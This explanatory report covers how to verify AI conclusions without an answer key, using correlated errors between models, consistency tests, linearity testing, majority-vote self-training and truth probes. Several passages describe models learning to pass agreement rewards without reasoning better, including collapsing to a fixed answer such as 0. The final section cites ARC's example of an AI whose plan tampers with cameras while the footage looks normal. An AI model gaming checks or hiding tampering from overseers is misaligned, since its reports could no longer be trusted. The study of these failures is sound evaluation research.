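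The method failed when the two models lacked the same knowledge. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions, Qwen's surprise scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the second model's surprise scored only 0.62, slightly better than the answering model's uncertainty at 0.58. A second model's surprise can be high for a correct answer if the wording is unfamiliar, and it may be low for an incorrect answer if the second model would have made the same mistake.

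Having the second model answer and comparing the two answers worked better, though it took more computing. This scored 0.90 on GSM8K. Gorbett and Jana tested only pairs in which the second model was more accurate, and none of their models had more than eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5 7B got 90% of the GSM8K problems right and was checking models that got 24% and 37% right, so its answers were close to an answer key. A tester checking conclusions beyond human skill may have no such model.

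On MMLU, the checker didn't need to be much more accurate than the model it checked. Pairing models of similar size from different families gave some of the best results, and the score was almost unrelated to the gap in accuracy. On the trivia questions, a more accurate checker did help, possibly because a checker can reject a wrong option it recognises as implausible, but needs to know the missing fact to flag a plausible name.

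### Can diversity be measured?

Counting shared mistakes requires an answer key, so a tester without one needs another way to choose systems that fail differently. Raw agreement is a poor substitute because two accurate systems agree whenever both are right. Two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues grouped their models by raw agreement and found that the strongest ones clustered together regardless of which company made them, but accuracy alone explains some of that pattern.

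Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried comparing the patterns in models' writing. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. If two texts share patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space than it needs to store them separately. Let C(x) be the compressed size of text x and C(xy) that of the two texts joined. The distance between them is

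(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 130 bytes together, the distance is 30/120, or 0.25. If they compress to 210 bytes together, the distance is 110/120, or about 0.92.

Two texts can also seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances could explain. The remainder reflected the order of the characters.

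They then checked whether the more distant pairs shared fewer mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. They counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, and corrected for tempting options using how often other models converged on a wrong answer to the same question. This measure of correlated failure fell from 0.167 in the least diverse group of pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse. When pairs were grouped by how much their responses differed in meaning, the measure was nearly the same in the lowest group (0.141) and the highest (0.139).

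After Tieman and Markou accounted for accuracy and differences in meaning, the rank correlation between diversity and correlated failure was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but it was so weak that choosing a pair by this measure would be only slightly better than choosing at random. Without the shuffling correction, more diverse pairs had slightly more correlated failures. Even the most diverse group shared mistakes more often than expected by chance.

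### Can diversity be engineered?

Choosing models from different companies appears to help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, after accounting for accuracy, models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 points on the other leaderboard. Sharing an architecture added another 8 points on the second leaderboard, where the researchers could identify it.

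Agreement with a less accurate system can sometimes provide better confirmation. Suppose the 80% accurate system from the start of the section is paired with one that is only 60% accurate but makes independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. Their agreed answers would be wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 9% for the two 80% systems that share mistakes. But they would agree on only 51% of the questions instead of 79%, leaving more answers unconfirmed.

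Choosing more diverse models can also make results worse if those models are less accurate. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

Testers can also keep the model and vary the method, as in the problem about 66666, where converting the number to decimal exposed the faulty shortcut. Asking for a different method takes little effort, but the model may still misunderstand the question in the same way both times. Knight and Leveson's critics hoped that more disciplined development would prevent shared failures, but the NASA programs show that such failures can still occur. Tieman and Markou leave open whether deliberately combining distant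 models makes a group more reliable.

### Successive versions of one model

An old and a new version of a model often share training data and design, so their agreement is especially weak evidence that an answer is correct. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision chose the same wrong option on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues note that the vision model is built on the related language model.

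Suppose two such versions are each wrong on 20% of questions, are both wrong on 18%, and give the same wrong answer on 97% of those. About 18% of the answers they agree on are then wrong, so agreement lowers the chance of error by less than two percentage points.

If testers know the old version's error rate, they can detect this problem from a low disagreement rate without an answer key. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate and 1% disagreement, at least 4% of the agreed answers are wrong.

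Using the old version to mark the new one's answers also penalizes improvement, because when the new version corrects one of the old version's mistakes, the old version marks the correction as an error. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges scored less accurate models too high, because they accepted the mistakes they shared, and scored more accurate models too low.

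## How much more likely is a conclusion to be right after it passes?

In the LGMT experiment, which tested models on rewritten logic problems, GPT-5.2 answered 73.3% of the original problems correctly. When it passed the test by giving the same answer to the rewritten version, it was right 77.6% of the time. Passing made an answer only slightly more likely to be right, because most of GPT-5.2's wrong answers passed too. In a few mathematical settings, however, a long run of passes can establish that a program is right on nearly every input.

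### From violations to errors

Let v be the violation rate for pairs of problems that should get the same answer. Since every violation includes a wrong answer, the error rates e₁ on the source cases and e₂ on the follow-up cases must satisfy

e₁ + e₂ ≥ v,

so the average error rate is at least v/2. GPT-5.2 had violations in 26.76% of its pairs, which puts its average error rate at 13.4% or more. The answer key shows that the true figure was at least 29.8%. The minimum also applies only to both versions together, since all the errors could be in the rewritten ones.

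The same reasoning works for larger groups. If a system answers five versions of a problem True, True, True, False and Unknown, at most three answers can be right, so at least two are wrong.

No violation rate puts a useful ceiling on errors. A system with no violations might be right about everything or wrong about everything. (Yes/no questions have an odd exception. Exactly one answer in each violating pair is right, so the average error rate can't exceed 1 − v/2. But this ceiling is 100% for a system that never contradicts itself.)

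In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) gets somewhat further by counting how often each of several judges gives each answer. In one example, GPT-4 compared 25 pairs of AI responses and called three of them ties. If eight pairs were really ties, GPT-4 recognised at most three of those eight. That conclusion needs an assumption about how many ties there were.

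### What one pass is worth

The likelihood ratio of a pass is

share of right answers that pass / share of wrong answers that pass.

The tester starts with the odds that an answer is right, which are the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. If the answer passes, the tester multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio to get the updated odds.

Zhou and colleagues had an answer key, so their published percentages are enough to calculate the ratio, although they don't report it themselves. With step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples, GPT-5.2's pairs divide into

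- 56.84% with two right answers
- 26.76% with different answers (violations)
- 16.40% with the same wrong answer twice.

GPT-5.2 was right on the source case in 73.34% of pairs and wrong in 26.66%. Its right answers passed 56.84 / 73.34 = 77.5% of the time, and its wrong answers passed 16.40 / 26.66 = 61.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.775 / 0.615, or about 1.26. A pass raises the odds of a right answer from 2.75 to 3.47, and the probability from 73.3% to 77.6%.

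For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 60.97% of pairs had two right answers and 18.19% had the same wrong answer twice. Right answers passed 82.9% of the time and wrong ones 68.7%, so right answers were 1.21 times as likely to pass. The table shows the same calculation for all six models.

| Model | Source answer right | Right after a pass | Right after a violation | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
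| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 1.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 77.6% | 61.7% | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 73.9% | 57.7% | 1.22 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 77.0% | 60.3% | 1.21 |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 72.1% | 59.7% | 1.14 |

A violation changed the probability more than a pass did, but even then the source answer was more likely right than wrong.

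A model that seldom contradicts itself doesn't necessarily produce more credible passes. DeepSeek Reasoner had the most violations of the six models, but its passes were the strongest evidence of a correct answer because only half of its wrong answers passed. The strength of this evidence also depended on the prompt. When DeepSeek Reasoner gave only its answer, the ratio was 1.05, so a pass was almost no evidence that the answer was right. When it reasoned step by step after seeing worked examples, the ratio was 1.59, although its violation rate was almost the same.

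A stronger test would have to catch more wrong answers. If only 10% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers had passed, and right answers had passed as often as before, the ratio would have been 7.75 and a pass would have raised the chance of a right answer to 95.5%.

The probability that a conclusion is right after it passes also depends on the starting odds. Suppose a model has only a 10% chance of solving an open problem. A pass with a ratio of 1.26 would raise that to 12.3%. Nobody knows whether the ratio from textbook logic problems applies to open ones.

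### Why several passes don't multiply

Ten tests with a ratio of 1.26 each would have a combined ratio of 1.26¹⁰ ≈ 10 if their results were independent of one another, both for right answers and for wrong ones. Passing all ten would then raise the chance that GPT-5.2's answer is right from 73.3% to 96.5%.

This is valid only if the tests are independent both among right answers and among wrong ones. An answer that is wrong because the model misread the problem may survive most rewordings, so once it has passed one test, it is more likely than other wrong answers to pass the next. For two tests, the correct ratio is

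ratio of the first pass × P(passes the second | right, passed the first) / P(passes the second | wrong, passed the first).

The tester therefore has to measure the second test on answers that have already passed the first.

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a model's right answers and 35% of its wrong ones would survive any rewording, and that the rest sometimes fail. Right answers could then be 1.26 times as likely as wrong ones to pass a single test. As the tester adds rewordings, more of the less stable answers fail, and the ratio for passing every test approaches 0.70 / 0.35, or 2. The chance that an answer is right would then level off at about 85%, however many more tests it passed.

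Zhou and colleagues suggest checking each source problem against several rewritten versions. This would help most if the different rewrites caught different mistakes.

### Repeating, paraphrasing and changing the context

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested which kinds of consistency best predict correctness. They asked models the same question repeatedly, paraphrased it, or put an irrelevant sentence before it. For example, they put a remark that many tourists had visited an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace.

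For the last method, they collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 to versions with an added sentence. Their consistency score is

1 − distance between the two distributions of answers,

with the distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows how often each method ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one, averaged over 16 models (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| Questions | Model's stated confidence | Paraphrase | Repetition | Changed context |
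|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.532 | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| Biographical facts (FActScore) | 0.496 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.528 | 0.778 | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.490 | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 0.542 | 0.634 | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 0.496 | 0.547 | 0.577 | 0.597 |

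Changing the context worked best on all six sets, but it beat repetition by only 0.015 to 0.079. Asking the identical question again already provided most of the useful information. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repetition every time. Wu and colleagues suggest one reason is that some paraphrases changed the question's meaning.

These averages combine models with different results. On the statistics questions, changed context scored 0.751 for Mistral Medium 3, and repetition scored 0.629. For Llama 3.1 70B, repetition scored higher, at 0.598 compared with 0.549 for changed context.

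The added sentences must not change the correct answer. Wu and colleagues found no consistent rise or fall in accuracy when they added them to the statistics questions, though they note that this doesn't prove that every sentence is harmless.

Their score also has the weakness that a model guessing at random would count as highly consistent, because its spread of guesses would be the same with and without the added sentence. Similarly, a forecaster that always answers 50% is mostly coherent.

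Wu and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by accuracy and consistency. One group, which they call "biased", contains questions that the models answer consistently but usually get wrong. The statistics questions included a large cluster of these, and no kind of consistency predicted correctness well there.

Some of that cluster may come from the experiment itself. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the statistics questions, the average gap between the consistency score and accuracy was 0.82, so the model was highly consistent but right less than a fifth of the time. Random guessing among four options would have done better, so a problem with the answer format or the marking is at least as plausible as a shared misconception.

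### What a run of passes rules out

Suppose a system passes n tests and fails none. If its true violation rate were v, the chance of this would be

(1 − v)ⁿ.

If all n tests pass, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any violation rate v that would make the chance of n passes smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on v of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is about 10% after 30 passes, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

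This limit applies only to problems drawn in the same way as the ones tested, so 300 passes on exam questions don't put a limit on the violation rate for research problems. 300 rewordings of one question don't count as 300 questions, because they show only how stable the system is on that question. If a developer fixes each failure and reruns the same tests, the eventual clean run is no longer a random sample.

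Finding rare failures takes very large samples. Leela, the chess program, gave values that differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.01% of positions with a single legal move. A tester who tried 300 such positions would have a 97% chance of finding no failure of that size. The tester would need about 30,000 positions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A consistently wrong system can pass any number of tests, so to learn how often wrong answers pass, testers need some answers they know are wrong.

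### Planting errors to measure a test

Software engineers deliberately put errors into a working program to see whether their tests catch them. Each copy with a small change, such as a plus sign replaced with a minus, is called a mutant. The share of mutants that the tests catch is a measure of the tests' power.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) used this method in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* to compare metamorphic tests with a real answer key. They generated 4,733 mutants of five Java programs. Computer science students at four universities had three hours of training, then up to ninety minutes per program to think of metamorphic relations. Working separately, they came up with 99 different valid ones.

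The researchers compared these relations with two other ways of testing. The weaker one ran a program on random inputs and noticed only crashes. The stronger one compared every output with that of the original program, which served as the answer key. They scored the relations by

(mutants caught by the relations − mutants caught by crashes) / (mutants caught by the answer key − mutants caught by crashes).

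A score of 0 means that checking the relations adds nothing beyond watching for crashes, and a score of 1 means that it works as well as checking against the answer key.

| What the program does | Mutants | Relations | Score with all relations | Average number needed to reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a point's nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Simplifies a finite automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
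| Packs items into several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplies matrices that are mostly zeros | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Chooses sets that cover a list of items | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Scores above 1 are possible because the metamorphic tests used some inputs that the comparison with the answer key did not.

The relations also exposed three faults that nobody had planted, two in the knapsack program and one in the matrix program. The fault in the matrix program was a line that set the wrong entry in a list, and 17 of the program's 22 relations detected it.

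The relations varied widely in usefulness. On their own, 19 of the 99 scored at least 0.9, while 14 scored below 0.1. Liu and colleagues asked four experienced people to group similar relations, then compared selections drawn from different groups with random selections. In 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program, the varied selections caught significantly more mutants on average and did so significantly more reliably. This fits the earlier calculation, in which extra passes add little evidence if the same wrong answers survive every test.

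These results look much better than LGMT's, but they measure something different. Each mutant ran on up to a thousand inputs, and a single violation was enough to catch it. LGMT gave each of GPT-5.2's answers one chance to fail, and only 38.5% of the wrong ones did. Someone testing a program for faults can keep trying new inputs, but someone checking one particular conclusion has far fewer independent chances to catch a mistake.

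### Planting errors in reasoning

To evaluate their checks on AI reasoning, testers could insert errors into correct arguments about solved problems and count how many the checks catch. They would also have to run the checks on the unaltered arguments, because the likelihood ratio also depends on how often right conclusions pass.

Suppose the checks catch 80% of planted errors and pass 95% of correct arguments. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, so passing would raise a conclusion's chance of being right from 60% to 88%. If the same checks caught only 40% of the errors on unsolved problems, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, and passing would raise the chance only to 70%. The planted errors are therefore informative only if they are about as easy to catch as the system's own errors on unsolved problems.

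That is hard to ensure. Mutants contain small slips in programs that otherwise work, but a model may misunderstand the whole question and reach the wrong conclusion through an argument with no slips. A check that catches most reversed signs might catch few misunderstandings, because the model may misunderstand the rewritten problem too.

Planted errors also have to be real errors, unlike the correct step that von Recum and colleagues presented as faulty. If testers count harmless changes as errors that their checks missed, they will underestimate how well the checks work. They could overestimate it if a model rejects errors it didn't make more easily than its own, which would fit Macar and colleagues' results on inserted sentences.

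Real mistakes make better test material. After experts find an error in a model's work, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, testers can see whether their checks would have caught it. But experts are more likely to find some kinds of errors than others, so a collection of real mistakes may leave out the kinds that everyone overlooks.

Right conclusions may also pass less often on harder problems. Correct arguments about these problems are often longer, so a model has more chances to make a mistake when it repeats one for a rewritten problem. If right conclusions pass 70% of the time instead of 95%, the ratio of their pass rate to that of wrong conclusions falls, even if the checks catch as many errors as before.

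### When passing does prove something

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test in which passes limit errors as well as violations. It applies to linear functions, which satisfy

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

for every pair of inputs.

Suppose a program should multiply by 7 using only the numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, so that 7 × 58 = 406 becomes 6. The tester picks two inputs at random, say 13 and 58, and runs the program on both and on their sum, 71. A correct program returns 91, 6 and 97, and 91 + 6 = 97. If the first two outputs don't add up to the third in this arithmetic, at least one of the three is wrong.

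This metamorphic test is unusual because a theorem shows that a low violation rate implies a low error rate. *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, by Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, describes linearity tests in terms of the chance that a random check fails and the program's distance from linearity, which is the share of inputs on which it differs from the closest linear function. If the chance of failure, v, is below 2/9, the distance is at most 2v.

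Let P(x) be the program's output on x. For each random number r, the outputs imply that f(x) equals P(x + r) − P(r). If P(x) differs from the value implied most often, at least half of the possible checks on x fail. If this happens for a share d of inputs, the overall failure rate is at least d/2. The harder part of the proof shows that the values implied most often form a linear function.

The 2/9 limit is necessary. In suitably chosen wraparound arithmetic, a program that divides by three and rounds to the nearest whole number fails only two checks in nine, but when the range of numbers is large, it agrees with any given linear function on hardly any inputs.

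If a program passes 300 random tests, we can be 95% confident that its violation rate is below 1%, and therefore that it agrees with some linear function on at least 98% of inputs. The same holds for hundred-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, even though there are too many hundred-digit numbers to test them all.

The linear function might still be the wrong one. A program that returns 0 for every input passes every check, because 0 + 0 = 0. The tester therefore also needs a known answer. In this arithmetic, the value at 1 determines a linear function, so the tester only has to confirm that this value is 7. For strings of n bits, *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016) shows that n values determine the function on all 2ⁿ inputs. A hundred known answers are then enough to identify a function with more than 10³⁰ possible inputs.

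### Correcting a program with its own answers

The program might be wrong on exactly the input the tester cares about, even if it is right on 98% of the others. Self-correction solves this. To find f(x), the tester chooses a random r and calculates

P(x + r) − P(r).

If both outputs are right, the result is f(x) + f(r) − f(r), which is f(x).

Suppose a program that multiplies modulo 100 always returns 90 for 7 × 13, when it should return 91. The tester picks r = 58 and asks for 7 × 71 and 7 × 58 instead. The program returns 97 and 6, and their difference is the right answer, 91.

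This works because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any number, whatever x is. If the program is wrong on 2% of inputs, each of the two outputs has at most a 2% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 96% of the time. The tester can repeat the calculation with fresh random numbers and accept the most common result. With three attempts, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. Lecture notes from MIT describe the same method for programs that are wrong on up to an eighth of inputs. For those programs, a single attempt is right at least 75% of the time, and a majority of 15 attempts about 98% of the time.

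The theorem applies only if the program answers each input independently of what the tester asked before, so it doesn't cover a program that can recognise a series of checks and adapt its answers.

### Why forecasts and moral arguments are different

Self-correction depends on the fact that adding a random element to any element gives another random element, as UC Riverside's *SelfTestingCorrecting*, a page for a computer science class, explains. The tester can therefore replace one difficult input with two random ones, so a program that is right on most inputs can help find the answer for any input, including those it gets wrong.

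No known method converts a question about the chance of a recession into two randomly chosen forecasting questions whose answers determine that chance. A tester can ask about a recession, no recession, or a recession followed by an election defeat, but all these questions depend on the same economy. If the forecaster misunderstands that economy, all of its answers may be wrong.

The rules of probability also leave far more possibilities open than linearity does. Two different linear functions can agree on at most half of their inputs, so a program that is close to one can't also be close to another. A few known values are then enough to identify the right one. But two coherent forecasters can differ slightly on one question or greatly on all of them. Knowing that one of a forecaster's probabilities is right confirms only those that follow from it, such as the probability of the opposite event.

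People may not even agree on how the answers to two moral cases should be related. When they do, a rewritten case usually keeps the features that made the original hard. A difficult sentencing decision is still difficult when the defendant has a different name, even if a judge would probably get a randomly chosen case right.

Some mathematical conclusions have enough structure for tests to check part of them. Researchers have developed similar tests and corrections for polynomials, so a tester could use them on a long calculation inside an AI-written proof. This could confirm the calculation, but a person or a proof checker would still have to establish that the theorem follows from it.

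## Can a system learn to pass without reasoning better?

A system can learn to pass a consistency test without reasoning better. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a language model when its answers to the same mathematics problem agreed. The model improved at first, but with more training it gave nearly the same final answer to every problem. By then its answers agreed almost all the time, and its accuracy had collapsed.

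Suppose 90% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones pass a check, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. If training raises those shares to 99% and 97%, the ratio falls to 1.02. The model now passes far more often, but a pass is almost no evidence that its answer is right.

Training a model directly on the score is one way it can learn to pass without reasoning better. The model can earn the reward either by correcting its wrong answers or by making them consistent with each other.

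Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts that all have a true violation rate of 20%, and tests each on a different 100 problems. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will typically be about 12% or 13%, just by luck. Selection can also favor a prompt that really does reduce violations but also lowers accuracy, as with the prompt tested on DeepSeek Reasoner.

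A stable bias needs neither training nor selection. A model that has picked up a common misconception may be consistently wrong from the start.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics, the program usually checks answers against an answer key. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the key with a vote. The model attempted each problem 64 times, and the most common final answer was treated as correct. Attempts that ended in that answer received a reward of 1, and the others received 0.

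Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the questions from each test, without the answers. The table shows how often a single attempt by the model was right.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On the mathematics tests, a single attempt after training was more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote, so the model had done more than learn to copy its original votes. The gains still depended on what a model could already do. A smaller model's accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and by 17 on the hardest.

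This works even though the majority is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues explain this with what they call a "lucky hit", where a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from the majority answer, which is also wrong. For example, the hexadecimal number 66666 has 19 binary digits. Suppose eight attempts to find that number give 20 three times, and 17, 18, 21, 22 and 24 once each. The three attempts that gave the majority answer, 20, are wrongly rewarded, but the other five correctly earn 0.

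That explanation is incomplete, because only a wrong answer earns a reward in this example. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a better one. Each training step combines many problems into a single change to the model. In their measurements, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels on different problems pushed the model in unrelated directions and mostly cancelled out, while correct labels pushed it in a shared direction.

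Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct rewards. They estimated how closely the expected direction of training matched the direction under an answer key, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the score stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was −0.13. A model can therefore learn from many wrong labels if the errors are unrelated, but fewer errors with a common cause can mislead it.

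Training on votes also raised agreement among attempts more than it improved the majority answer. After 20 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points for single attempts but only 2.6 points for the majority answer. Training with an answer key raised them by 26.2 and 9.9 points, respectively. A tester who used the rise in agreement to judge the majority answers would have overestimated their improvement.

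### From agreement to collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of problems. On two of them, the best results from voting matched those from an answer key. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, the accuracy of the model trained by voting rose on separate tests for 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained with an answer key kept improving. The reward for agreement jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a stock answer.

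*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a model trained on majority votes reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave 0 as its final answer. The reward does not discourage this, because a model that answers 0 to every question earns the maximum reward when its answers always agree.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show mathematically why voting entrenches an answer. Let p be the share of attempts that end in the majority answer. If each round of training went as far as its reward allowed, the new share would be

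pk / (pk + 1 − p),

where k is a number above 1 that depends on how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. If p starts at 40% and k is 2, the share rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds and exceeds 99% after ten. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula, so whichever answer starts in the lead ends up with nearly all the attempts.

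The proof assumes that the majority answer to a problem never changes. This fits an experiment in which He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time with a related reward for confidence, and only 3 of 25 answers switched between right and wrong. But when a model trains on many problems together, what it learns from some can change its answers to others. In a study by Wilson and colleagues, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of them.

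These improvements didn't last in longer runs. He and colleagues tried five rewards based on a model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers, with many settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that all but one of its models failed under prolonged training, and the exception specialised in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues followed their models for only 20 steps, so their results don't contradict this.

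Small training sets were safer. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 128 problems or fewer, but always saw one with 512 or more. With few problems, the model seems to settle on an answer to each. That protects its general ability, though the answers can still be wrong. In one run with 32 problems, almost every majority answer was wrong and stayed wrong, even as the model improved on other tests.

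### What the remedies can fix

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies: stopping training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, taking the labels from a fixed copy of the original model, and training only on the easiest third of the problems. All three prevented or delayed the collapse. Fixed labels may make training less effective, however, since Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but provided much less of the useful training signal.

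Other researchers have changed how the vote works. *Co-rewarding* uses a rephrased version of each question when computing the reward, and its training was more stable than voting on the original questions, the rephrased ones or both together. But the paraphrase test is then part of the reward, so passing it is no longer independent evidence. A system that always gives the same answer would also pass. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and separately labels some answers as wrong. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind still depend on how often an answer appears.

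More attempts can't correct every error in a majority vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the error into two parts. With few attempts, the winning answer may be unrepresentative, which more attempts would correct. But the answer that would win after unlimited attempts may also be wrong, and they conclude that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method addresses only the error from having too few attempts.

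He and colleagues recommend rewards from checks outside the model, such as running a program or verifying a proof in Lean. These checks stay reliable as the model changes because they don't depend on the model's own evaluation. They are available only where checking an answer is easier than finding it, which rules out most long-range forecasts and moral judgments.

### Looking for truth inside a model

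*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for consistency in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that if a model represents whether statements are true, that representation should behave consistently under negation, and that few other features would.

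CCS turns a question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, go to a small classifier called a probe. The probe gives each statement a probability of being true. Call these y for the "yes" statement and n for the "no" statement. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible, added up over many questions:

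(y + n − 1)² + (smaller of y and n)².

The first part is the negation check that earlier experiments applied to forecasters. The second part penalises a probe that assigns everything a probability of 50%, which would otherwise pass the negation check. The calculation doesn't use correct answers.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect score while tracking any yes/no feature of the questions. For example, if someone adds the word "banana" or "shed" at random to each of four questions, a probe that answers "yes" whenever it finds "banana" can achieve a perfect score.

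| Question | Correct answer | Added word | y | n | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is 7 a prime number? | Yes | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is ice hotter than steam? | No | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe gets two of the four questions right, the same as a coin toss would on average. A probe that got all four right would also have a penalty of 0, so the penalty can't distinguish the two probes.

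A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly confident. If a probe gives a pair 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the numbers reverses its answer and leaves the penalty at 0.01. For pairs that don't add up to 1, the proof uses a slightly corrected penalty. Each question's answer can be reversed separately because the negation check never compares one question with another. With ten questions, all 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible sets of answers can achieve the same score.

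The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews. Normally the probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones. When the researchers ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

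The same thing happened with a more natural distraction. The researchers inserted a sentence giving a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice never stated her opinion on the question being tested, but the prompt showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then answered questions about companies as she would have, although they were accurate on other topics.

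CCS also made much the same predictions as a standard method that finds the direction in which activations vary most and does not use consistency. The probes seem to have found whatever was most prominent in the activations, which in ordinary prompts was often the correct answer.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later paper on these probes, accepts part of the criticism. CCS removes the obvious difference between statements ending in "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. Burns had suggested that only a few features would resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text.

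Testing extra relations would rule out some of the probes that pass without tracking the truth. The "banana" probe would fail the consequence check as soon as it accepted "Lawton Park is in Seattle" and rejected "Lawton Park is in Washington". But a probe that tracked a sensible person's beliefs would pass, even when that person was mistaken.

### Reporting what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) describes a version of this problem that more checks may not solve. In its example, an AI system predicts what security cameras will show if someone carries out a given plan. Some plans would tamper with the cameras, and the system's internal prediction would include the tampering even though the footage looked normal.

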